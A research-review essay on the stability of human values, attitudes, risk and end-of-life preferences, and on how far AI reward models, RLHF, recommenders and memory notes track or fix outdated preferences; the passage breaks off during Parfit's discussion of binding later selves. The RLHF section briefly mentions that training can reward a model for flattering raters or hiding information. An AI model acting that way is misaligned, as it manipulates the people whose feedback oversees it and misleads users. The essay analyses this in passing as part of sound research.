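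Measurement error also looks like change, because people misread questions, answer in a hurry or pick a neighbouring box. A correlation of 0.70 between two waves of a survey could mean that preferences changed, that the questionnaire is imprecise, or both, and researchers can't tell which from two waves alone.

The sociologist David Heise proposed a way to separate them in 1969, using three waves. Write $r_{12}$, $r_{23}$ and $r_{13}$ for the correlations between the waves. Let $\rho$ be the *reliability* of the questions, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Let $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ be the *stabilities*, the correlations that error-free questions would give. If reliability is the same in every wave and errors are unrelated, then

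$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}.$$

Error lowers each correlation once, however long the interval. Real change accumulates, so only $r_{13}$ contains both stabilities. Solving the equations gives

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}}.$$

Suppose neighbouring waves correlate at 0.70 and the first and third at 0.63. Reliability is then 0.49/0.63, or about 0.78, and stability is 0.63/0.70 = 0.90, so most of the apparent change is error. All of it would be error if the first and third waves also correlated at 0.70, because stability would then be 1, and all of it would be real if they correlated at 0.49, because reliability would then be 1.

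### From stability to staleness

If the waves are a year apart and the same stability applies every year, the correlation between a person's first preferences and their present ones is $s^t$ after $t$ years. It falls to one half after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln s}$$

years, which is about 6.6 years for a stability of 0.90 and about 23 years for 0.97.

Suppose Alice cares more about her health than her neighbour does. If such preferences follow a bell curve in each wave, the chance that she still cares more at a later wave is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, where $r$ is the error-free correlation between the two waves. That chance is 86% when $r$ is 0.90 and 67% when it is 0.50. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a target at its half-life, where $r$ is 0.50, carries only a little information about how Alice differs from other people.

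Half-lives are also very sensitive to small errors. In the example above, the half-life would be about 12 years if the true value of $r_{13}$ were 0.66 instead of 0.63, and 4.5 years if it were 0.60.

The larger uncertainty is whether change compounds at all. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) point out in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that Heise's method assumes each year's preferences start from the previous year's and that changes persist until something else alters them. If people instead fluctuate around a lasting baseline, the correlation drops at first and then levels off, and may never reach one half.

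### Basic values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers broad goals such as security, achievement and power. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The original theory has ten values and a later version has 19.

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave 270 people, aged 20 to 28 at the start, a values questionnaire three times at four-year intervals. The correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so the participants' values seem to have become more settled as they grew older.

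The group's average values also changed. Power, concern for others and the "conservation" values, which favour order and the familiar, became more important, while achievement became less important. A rank-order correlation would not show these shared shifts.

Vecchione and colleagues also compared how each person ranked their values over time, which is closer to what matters for an AI objective fixed to one person's preferences. For three-quarters of the participants, the correlation between earlier and later rankings was above 0.45 over the first interval and above 0.61 over the second. The remaining quarter's initial rankings would have been a poor guide to their values after only four years, although some of the mismatch must be measurement error.

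Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a national sample of 3,962 people in New Zealand aged 25 to 75 for three years and described their values as highly stable. The exception was conservation values among women, which were most stable at about age 50 and less so afterwards. According to Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a secondary account, the correlations in the study were between 0.58 and 0.60.

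Those numbers don't seem to show high stability. Without correcting for measurement error, a correlation of 0.59 over three years implies a half-life of about four years. But if the questions had a reliability of 0.65, a figure chosen only for illustration, dividing by it would give a three-year stability of 0.91 and a half-life of about 21 years. So the same correlation could mean that the target goes out of date within a few years or that it lasts for decades.

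Teenagers' values seem to change faster than young adults'. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026), correlations between values measured three years apart ranged from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for obeying rules. That study used the 19 narrower values, which may be harder to measure reliably, so the gap between the two age groups could be smaller than it looks.

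It also reports how well each teenager's own ranking of values lasted. The overall correlation between earlier and later rankings averaged 0.66. But most people rank values in broadly similar ways, so even two strangers' rankings would partly agree. When the researchers counted only how each teenager differed from the average, the figure was 0.45. An AI objective fixed to a person's initial values can therefore look durable because it describes people in general, even as the parts specific to that person go out of date.

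Younger children's values change in a partly predictable direction. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* measured the values of 382 pupils six times over two years, starting at age 10. Personal success, power, independence and new experience all became more important to them. An educational assistant fixed to a ten-year-old's values would probably give these too little weight as the child grew older.

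Changes in a person's values are connected. In four longitudinal studies, *The structure of intraindividual value change* found that when one value became more important to someone, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. If Alice comes to care more about adventure, she will probably care less about security. An assistant with an objective fixed to her earlier values would then give adventure too little weight and security too much, and both errors would make the holiday it plans for her too cautious.

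The evidence for change is stronger over decades. Sociotype cites research on two German panels, spanning more than 25 years, which concluded that adults' values are not stable across the lifespan. In an earlier study, Kelly tested engaged couples in the 1930s and again twenty years later. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) compares his results with one-year retests, where most differences between the two tests should be measurement error because people have had little time to change. It concludes that values are not perfectly stable.

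### Social and political attitudes

Kiley and Vaisey tested directly whether changes in attitudes last. They compared two accounts of how person $i$ arrives at an answer $y$ in wave $t$:

$$\text{active updating: } y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}, \qquad \text{settled dispositions: } y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}.$$

In both models, $v_{it}$ is whatever influences the person's answer on that occasion, including error. Under active updating, that influence becomes part of the person's new position, whereas under settled dispositions the person returns to a lifelong baseline $U_i$.

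The accounts make different predictions about a third wave. If people update, their second answer is the best guide to their third, and the first adds nothing. If they are settled, the first and second answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\, y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\beta\, y_{i1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how predictable the third answer is, and $\varphi$ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate more updating.

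They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, using panels that were each interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for about 40% of the questions, and $\varphi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most questions.

One survey question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second wave than in the first. If all these changes were temporary, about half of them (129) should have given their second answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change. By the same calculation, the share was below 1% for most questions and never exceeded 5%.

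This subtraction probably undercounts the people who changed for good. If $x$ people did and half of the other $257 - x$ happened to repeat their second answer, then $x + (257-x)/2 = 147$, which gives $x = 37$, or 1.6% of the sample. Even if all the percentages were doubled, lasting change would still be rare.

A second method gave a stronger result. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed each panel separately, giving 536 combinations of question and panel. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these, a model of active updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

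The exceptions suggest when attitudes do change:

- All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but mostly because younger people with different views replaced older ones.
- On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found updating only up to the age of 30. A few questions showed the reverse, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because people don't think about the matter until later in life.
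- Views on the ideal family size, and on whether children should obey or think for themselves, showed some lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that becoming a parent might explain it.

Confidence in the federal government's executive branch had the highest $\varphi$, but the updating came almost entirely from the panel in which a new president took office between the first two waves. People may have judged both presidents by the same standards, so a target based on those standards might have stayed accurate even though one based on their confidence would have gone out of date.

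If most attitudes are settled, the main weakness of a fixed target is that it depends on the day it was set. A single answer reflects the person's mood and mistakes that day, so the target is somewhat wrong from the start but gets little worse over time. An average of several answers would be a better target than the most recent one.

Kiley and Vaisey's evidence suggests that many attitudes already change mainly as generations replace one another, which personal assistants with fixed objectives wouldn't prevent. Holding adults to their earlier views might therefore slow social change less than in Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, where people keep learning throughout life. The greater danger would be to people under 30, who are still forming the views they will later hold.

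But four years is a short time, and neither method detects slow change well. Kiley and Vaisey's formula also absorbs any shift shared by everyone into the constant $\alpha$, and measurement error pushes $\varphi$ towards 0.5. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used longer panels and found strong evidence of lasting change in people's attitudes and values over their lives. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and attitudes and values also fluctuated a lot from year to year.

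The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers disagreed because they tested whether people change instead of measuring how much. Small, lasting changes can be too rare to detect over four years but still add up over forty years.

### Attitudes to risk and waiting

The largest body of evidence concerns willingness to take risks. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 579,114 people from 33 panels. They compared three kinds of measure: people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, reports of how often they do risky things such as smoking, and choices in tasks such as lotteries.

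Their model allows for both lasting change and a stable baseline. The expected correlation between answers given $t$ years apart is

$$r(t) = \rho\,\big[(1-c) + c\,s^t\big],$$

where $\rho$ is again reliability, $c$ is the share of the real differences between people that can change, and $s$ is how much of the changeable part carries over each year. With $c = 0$, the formula describes settled dispositions. With $c = 1$, it gives the compounding behind the half-life calculation.

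Two sets of parameters can give the same correlation after one year but very different correlations after twenty. If we ignore error by setting $\rho = 1$, then with $c = 1$ and $s = 0.90$, the correlation is 0.90 after one year and 0.12 after twenty. With $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.80$, it is also 0.90 after one year, but still 0.51 after twenty, and it never falls below 0.50. These values are illustrations, not Bagaïni and colleagues' estimates. We can therefore infer little about the distant future from a one-year correlation unless data from longer intervals support the inference.

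Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations between repeated measurements fell substantially as the interval grew, but they also found long-term stability. Average reliability was 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reported behaviour and only 0.25 for choices in tasks. Within reported behaviour, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age.

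The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average for any two and about 0.1 or less for measures of different kinds. Someone who rates themselves as cautious might still make risky choices in a lottery. Low reliability explained very little of the variation in agreement, so better questionnaires might not bring the measures into line. For an assistant that manages someone's savings, the choice of measure could matter more than how long ago the target was set, because two targets set on the same day using different measures may differ more than two set ten years apart using the same one.

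Evidence on time preferences, or how people weigh rewards now against rewards later, is thinner. *Measuring time and risk preferences* tested two choice tasks and found that individuals' discount rates (how much less they value a delayed reward) were "remarkably stable over time". This contrasts with the low reliability of tasks in Bagaïni and colleagues' much larger dataset, although that dataset covered only risk. The discount rates matched people's reported financial decisions but had little connection with their decisions in other areas, so Alice's patience with money may be a poor guide to her patience with a diet.

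### Wishes about treatment near the end of life

Medicine already uses fixed targets in advance care planning, where people record which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. Doctors may consult the record years later.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies that measured how many preferences stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70% did. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it, and seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than older people without serious illness.

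A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), examined 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of these studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

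The share of patients counted as unstable depends heavily on how often researchers ask, because Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable after a single change. Suppose a patient has a settled preference for comfort over longer life but has a 10% chance of giving the other answer at each interview. The chance of recording a change is 18% with two interviews and 52% with seven, the largest number in the review, even though the patient's underlying preference never changed.

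Among the 15 better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed their wishes was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment, but the length of follow-up made no detectable difference. If wishes drifted steadily, there should be more change in longer studies, so many of these wishes probably fluctuate instead. Murali and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory because there were so few studies.

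Some fluctuation is real change rather than error, however. In the reviewed studies, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and those who felt hopeless were more likely to put quality of life ahead of length. A patient may mean each answer at the time. If a decision is made during a temporary change, a target fixed to the patient's usual wish will conflict with what they want at that moment.

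The stage of an illness may also affect how likely patients are to change their goals. In *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, 4 of 15 patients in the early phase changed their goals, compared with 12 of 14 in the late phase. The groups are tiny, but the reported triggers are plausible: new symptoms, the course of the disease and events such as the death of a close relative.

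It is unclear whether people's broad aims last longer than their specific choices. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an acute illness. At each point, most of them rated five aims as important, including comfort, independence and staying out of hospital, while only 32–43% rated extending life as important. These are group percentages, so they could stay steady even if individuals changed in opposite directions. Murali and colleagues looked at individuals and found no difference in how often broad goals and specific preferences changed.

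### Do people expect to change?

Someone deciding whether to fix an AI's objective has to predict how long it will suit them. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) suggests that people predict this badly. The researchers asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade or how much they would change in the next. At every age, people believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little.

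If 30-year-olds expect less change than 40-year-olds remember, either the younger group underestimates how much they will change or the older group overestimates how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves and that supporting the claim required data on actual change.

Later research with such data produced a different result, at least for life satisfaction. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) followed a sample of American adults and found that most had predicted their future satisfaction accurately or had expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that this analysis looked at average trends instead of differences between individuals. The dispute doesn't settle the question for values and preferences, because someone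 can become more satisfied with life without wanting anything different from it.

Expecting little change is probably more reasonable for some preferences than for others. Judging by the General Social Survey, a 45-year-old who expects to keep their views on gender roles for the next few years will usually be right. A healthy person has much weaker grounds for expecting their treatment preferences to stay the same after a cancer diagnosis.

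### Rates by kind of preference

The figures below use different scales, so they can't be ranked from fastest to slowest. They don't cover everyday tastes in films or food, because the main records of how those tastes change come from recommender systems.

| Kind of preference | People studied | Interval | Result | Does the figure separate error from change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic values (Vecchione and colleagues, 2026) | Teenagers | 3 years | Correlations of 0.30–0.56 | No |
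| Basic values (Vecchione and colleagues, early adulthood) | Aged 20–28 at the start | 4 years, twice | Average correlations of 0.69, then 0.77 | No |
| Basic values (Milfont and colleagues; figures from Sociotype) | Aged 25–75 | 3 years | Correlations of 0.58–0.60 | No |
| Social and political attitudes (Kiley and Vaisey) | US adults | 2 years | Lasting change in under 1% of people on most questions, or under 2% with the fuller count | Mostly |
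| Willingness to take risks, self-rated (Bagaïni and colleagues) | All ages from 10 | Up to about 20 years | Reliability of 0.61; correlations fall with time, with some long-term stability | Yes |
| Willingness to take risks, choices in tasks (Bagaïni and colleagues) | All ages from 10 | Mostly shorter | Reliability of 0.25; correlations fall less with time | Yes |
| End-of-life wishes (Auriemma and colleagues) | Patients and older adults | Varied | Over 70% of preferences stable in 17 of 24 studies | No |
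| End-of-life goals and wishes (Murali and colleagues) | Seriously ill patients | Up to 6 years | At least half of patients changed in 10 of 25 studies | No |

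## Which AI systems have fixed targets, and how fast do those go out of date?

When someone's preferences change, an AI system's target goes out of date only if developers don't update it. Most developers don't explicitly choose whose preferences to use at which moment, so Carroll and colleagues work out which objective each common training method resembles. They warn that the matches are informal and depend on simplifying assumptions.

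### A frozen reward model can still follow changing preferences

Many AI systems learn from a *reward model*, a reward function that developers fit to human feedback and then leave unchanged while they train an agent on it. Whether an unchanged reward model is a fixed target depends on whose preferences the feedback expressed and on what information the reward model has about the person.

Suppose a developer collects ratings from Bob at every step, and the recorded state includes what the system showed him at the step before, which indicates whether he is currently a conspiracy theorist. The reward model learns to score exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 if the previous step had no exposure and +100 if it did. Constant exposure over three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is the real-time total. The reward model's scores follow Bob's changing preferences even though the model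 itself stays fixed.

If the record leaves out what Bob has seen, the reward model can't distinguish natural Bob from influenced Bob and learns an average. Let $p$ be the share of ratings that come from natural Bob. The average scores are

$$\text{exposure: } 100 - 200p, \qquad \text{doing nothing: } 110p - 100.$$

Exposure scores higher unless $p$ is above about 0.65. The agent now has a fixed target, but it doesn't match the preferences of either version of Bob. The agent has an initial-preference objective only if every rating expresses the preferences Bob had at the start.

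Carroll and colleagues make three assumptions to avoid such mixtures:

- The recorded state contains enough information to identify the preference state of whoever gives the feedback.
- People in the same state and with the same preferences change in the same way, so developers can combine data from many people.
- Training covers the situations and preferences that the system will meet in use.

The first assumption is fairly reasonable for a recommender, because a user's history reveals a lot about their tastes. It is much less reasonable when hired raters judge conversations that contain no information about the raters. Carroll and colleagues expect that, without these assumptions, a reward model would almost certainly learn an arbitrary mix of several people's preferences, or of one person's preferences at different times.

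### How well each method fits

The therapy chatbot described earlier comes closest to having a fixed target, because its developer learns the user's preferences before any conversation, perhaps by asking questions, and uses them throughout training.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, also has a target fixed to the person's initial preferences if giving the demonstrations doesn't change those preferences. Alice might keep a food diary for a week so that her assistant can learn how she likes to eat. If keeping the diary makes her more careful about food, the later entries reflect different preferences from the first ones.

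A related method infers preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. Its target may mix preferences from different times. For example, Alice's kitchen could contain vegetables she bought yesterday and a deep fryer she bought five years ago.

In standard *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare replies from a language model, and developers train a reward model on the raters' choices. Carroll and colleagues interpret this method in two ways, neither of which makes it an initial-preference objective. If each word fragment the model produces is a step, the method resembles the final-preference objective, because raters judge the reply after reading all of it, when it may already have influenced them. If each whole reply is a step, the method resembles a *myopic* objective, which covers only the next step.

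The people who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually aren't its users, so training can reward the model for influencing raters, for instance by flattering them or hiding information. Once the model is in use, its standard for a good reply still comes from those raters, whatever a particular user later comes to prefer. In that sense a chatbot has a fixed target, though not one set by the user. It may still adapt when a user asks for something new, because raters generally prefer replies that do what the user asked.

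| Method | Whose judgement, and when | Closest objective | Fit with an initial-preference objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model learned from one user, then used over long simulated conversations | The user, before the interaction | Initial-preference | Close |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The person giving demonstrations | Initial-preference | Close if demonstrating doesn't change the person |
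| Inference from someone's surroundings | The person, at various earlier times | Initial-preference | Partial |
| Standard RLHF | Raters, after reading a reply | Final-preference or myopic | Loose |
| Long conversations with user feedback at every turn | The user, at each turn | Real-time | Poor |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | The user, at each click | Real-time | Poor |

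### How developers update the target

In published descriptions of RLHF, developers train the reward model either once or repeatedly. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most developers train a single reward model on pooled preferences, and typically need to retrain it or train a new one for new groups of people or new subject areas. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes online and iterative versions of RLHF, in which developers train the reward model repeatedly.

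General accounts of reward-model training don't show how often any particular company retrains. A recently trained model may still reflect old preferences, because a developer can train a new reward model on old comparisons. Developers can also change the target without new ratings by revising the written principles they train a model to follow.

Most recommenders that don't use reinforcement learning are retrained repeatedly on new data, according to Carroll and colleagues. This keeps them closer to users' current tastes, but it can also make them optimise over a longer horizon than their designers intended. Suppose a video service predicts how long a user will keep watching after each possible recommendation, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. The service chooses one video at a time, but how long the user keeps watching also depends on what it recommends next, so each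 retraining updates the predictions to reflect its latest behaviour. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions become accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. They add that changing conditions and extra filtering make this result less certain for real recommenders.

AI assistants often keep notes about each user and consult them when answering. A new note can change an assistant's behaviour without any retraining. But if the user's preferences change and the note isn't updated, the assistant may keep serving the old ones.

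### When the options change

A fixed target can fit worse over time because the person, the world, or the available options changed. It can also fit badly from the start because the first measurement was wrong. For example, Alice's assistant might keep suggesting a restaurant she no longer likes, one that has closed, or one she never liked but once rated highly by mistake.

Changes in the available options can cause a lot of staleness even when a person's preferences stay the same. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examines Google Discover, a personalised feed in which newer articles replace older ones and articles lose relevance with age. The researchers built a filter for these two effects that assessed the articles and not the users' tastes. Over a two-year deployment, it cut user reports of staleness by 54.9%. These reports probably understate how much staleness comes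 from changed preferences, because people easily recognise old news but may not notice that a feed reflects their old interests.

*SCaLRec* (2026) used a dataset from the location service Foursquare to test recommenders that reuse data saved from an earlier server request. Accuracy fell steadily as the gap since the data was saved grew from 0 to 5, 10 and 20. It fell faster when both the list of candidate recommendations and the numerical summary used to rank them were out of date than when only the summary was. The test doesn't distinguish lasting changes in taste from passing needs, such as wanting coffee after lunch.

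Published accuracy figures often give little information about how recommenders go out of date. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre explain in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) that researchers usually train a recommender on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, which measures performance only at one moment. Lavoura and colleagues propose also testing how well a retrained system keeps old patterns and picks up new ones.

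A reward model scores a language model's replies, and those replies change during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the language model may start to produce replies unlike any the raters saw. The reward model can then misjudge them even if the raters' preferences haven't changed. The same work lists changes in raters' labels over time as a separate problem.

### When the first measurement was wrong

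Short retests can reveal measurement error in feedback on AI systems too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called the reply much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

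Suppose nobody's preferences changed, and each person picked the reply they really preferred with probability $q$ each time. Ignoring ties, the two choices would agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which is 0.68 when $q = 0.8$. So the result is what we would expect if one judgement in five was wrong and no preferences changed. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

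Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in a dataset called PRISM who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale:

- In 25 cases, they thought the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
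- In 14 cases, people seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. One gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
- In four cases, people seemed to have misunderstood the task or read carelessly.
- In one case, the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

This is decent evidence that many inconsistent ratings are errors. But Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by reading the content and didn't check whether anyone's new answer lasted, so they could have missed some real changes of mind.

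Such errors don't always average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If the consistent raters were closer to the truth, a target based on everyone's ratings would have been too permissive from the start.

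Developers could overlook these errors or mistake them for changes in people. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters didn't notice when researchers swapped their recorded choices, and reward models trained on the unstable labels looked normal on standard tests. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a fault in the models themselves. They can reverse their ranking of two replies after edits that don't change the meaning or people's preferences.

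Stored notes about users can also do harm even when they are recent. In the larger part of the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, 87 people built profiles from their ChatGPT history and recent experiences, and could edit them. They then compared replies that used the profiles with replies that didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the reply that used the profile in 38.7% of comparisons and the other reply in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

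The profiles were newly compiled, so age probably explains little of this. A correct and current fact about someone can still be irrelevant to their question. With ordinary instructions, people preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude Opus 5's replies when they used the profile, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The researchers chose pairs in which the profile made a substantial difference, so the percentages don't describe typical use.

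### When the person changes

People sometimes revise a judgement because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their conversations with chatbots, and rate them again when a later email suggested they might have acted on the advice. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those. The average fall was 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

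Of the five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change ($p = 0.045$), and with five tests and eight people this could be chance. The interviews are more informative about why ratings changed. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the employer had repealed the policy. She presumably wanted accurate information all along, so her first rating was uninformed. Her preference state still changed, because it includes beliefs. A target fixed to first ratings would reward convincing but wrong answers.

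Rating work may change how people judge. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated the same images twice, six months apart. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and most of the scores that changed moved by only one level. The researchers inspected the disagreements and concluded that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. That is plausible, but two rounds with one person aren't enough to distinguish a change in standards from ordinary inconsistency.

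Recommender researchers have long tried to detect changing tastes from dated records of behaviour, as Yehuda Koren did in 2009. An assistant may also have to infer a new preference from an event in someone's life before they state it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice such changes, using six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The model then has to choose the reply that best suits her from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

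All 25 models in the main test did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When they chose wrongly on a changed preference, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly.

The effect of outdated preferences is therefore consistent but small, and the models' low scores also have other causes. On one set of questions, average accuracy was 28.9% even when the preference hadn't changed. The test was also unusually hard because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations.

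Retrieval didn't improve accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models, accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with a standard keyword search. The search finds text that resembles the question, so it can miss a conversation about a promotion when the question is about how to give advice. Even when Li and colleagues supplied only the relevant conversations, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, so their main difficulty was inferring the new preference.

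The benchmark's designers know exactly when each simulated preference changed, so the benchmark can isolate changes in the person. But it can't show how often the notes about real users go out of date. To set a realistic rate of change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

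Those movements may not all be real changes. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of jumping that far because of carelessness or mood, between two and five of the six would jump after about 18% of events even if the events had no effect. Comparing these periods with similar ones when nothing new happened would show how much the events contributed.

### What a direct test would require

Researchers could measure how fast a reward model goes out of date by training it on people's comparisons, then having the same people judge the same pairs again after a few days and after a year. Agreement after a few days would give an estimate of measurement error, and any further drop in agreement after a year would suggest that the people had changed. If the model predicted their new judgements of the old pairs well but did badly on new pairs, its errors would more likely be due to a change in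 the options.

Existing data mostly can't be used to test how fast a reward model loses accuracy as people's preferences change. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed, since the same person rarely rates the same reply twice. The studies described here therefore give no monthly or yearly figure for this loss.

The test would also have to be large. If people agree with themselves 68% of the time after three days and a fraction $c$ of their preferences then reverse, expected agreement falls to

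$$0.68 - 0.36c.$$

When one preference in ten reverses, agreement falls only to 64.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need around 2,700 independent comparisons at each interval, but the three-day study had 75.

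## Should a person's earlier preferences bind their later self?

If someone's preferences change, whether to keep following the earlier ones depends on how much authority those have over the later ones, even when the record of them is perfect. Philosophers have mostly discussed this through cases in which one person must decide whether to hold another to an earlier wish.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age, he loses his ideals and asks her to consent.

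If his wife refuses, she treats him the way an agent would if its objective were fixed to his initial preferences. With small changes, the story is also a good test of the other arguments for and against binding.

### Ulysses and the mast

Before sailing past the Sirens, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he asks for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used the story as a model of *precommitment*, in which people who expect to act irrationally restrict their own options beforehand. The case for obeying the original order has three premises: Ulysses judges well when he gives it, the song will distort his judgement for a while, and he will be glad afterwards that the crew ignored him.

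Many everyday reversals look similar. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes people who prefer the larger of two rewards while both are far off, but switch to the smaller one when it is about to arrive. A common formula for this pattern gives a reward of size $A$, due in $d$ months, a present value of

$$V = \frac{A}{1+d}.$$

Suppose the smaller reward is 10 in May and the larger is 15 in June. In March the person values them at about 3.3 and 3.8 and prefers to wait. In May the person values them at 10 and 7.5 and takes the smaller reward. Someone who discounted the future by the same percentage every month would never switch. A person who foresees the switch has a reason to put the smaller reward out of reach, as Alice did with fast food.

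Nearness may not distort judgement the way the Sirens do. Plato thought that we care less about distant pleasures because we misjudge them. Parfit imagines someone who pictures a pain and a pleasure as vividly as possible and only then learns that the pain would be immediate and the pleasure a year away. Parfit is sure that, in his own case, learning this would not make the pleasure seem less vivid. If he is right, taking the smaller reward in May needn't be a mistake, and the case for binding the person who takes it is weaker than the case for binding Ulysses.

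Parfit compares the nobleman with someone who makes a friend promise never to give them cigarettes. The friend can ignore later pleas because addiction clouds judgement, as extreme pain or temptation can. But when nothing clouds a person's judgement, most of us think they can release others from a promise at any time. That reason for ignoring pleas doesn't apply to the middle-aged nobleman, who is calm and well informed. Nor will he be grateful tomorrow that his wife refused.

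### If the later self is somebody else

Parfit offers a different argument for refusing him:

1. Only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it.
2. What matters in being the same person over time is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and this comes in degrees.
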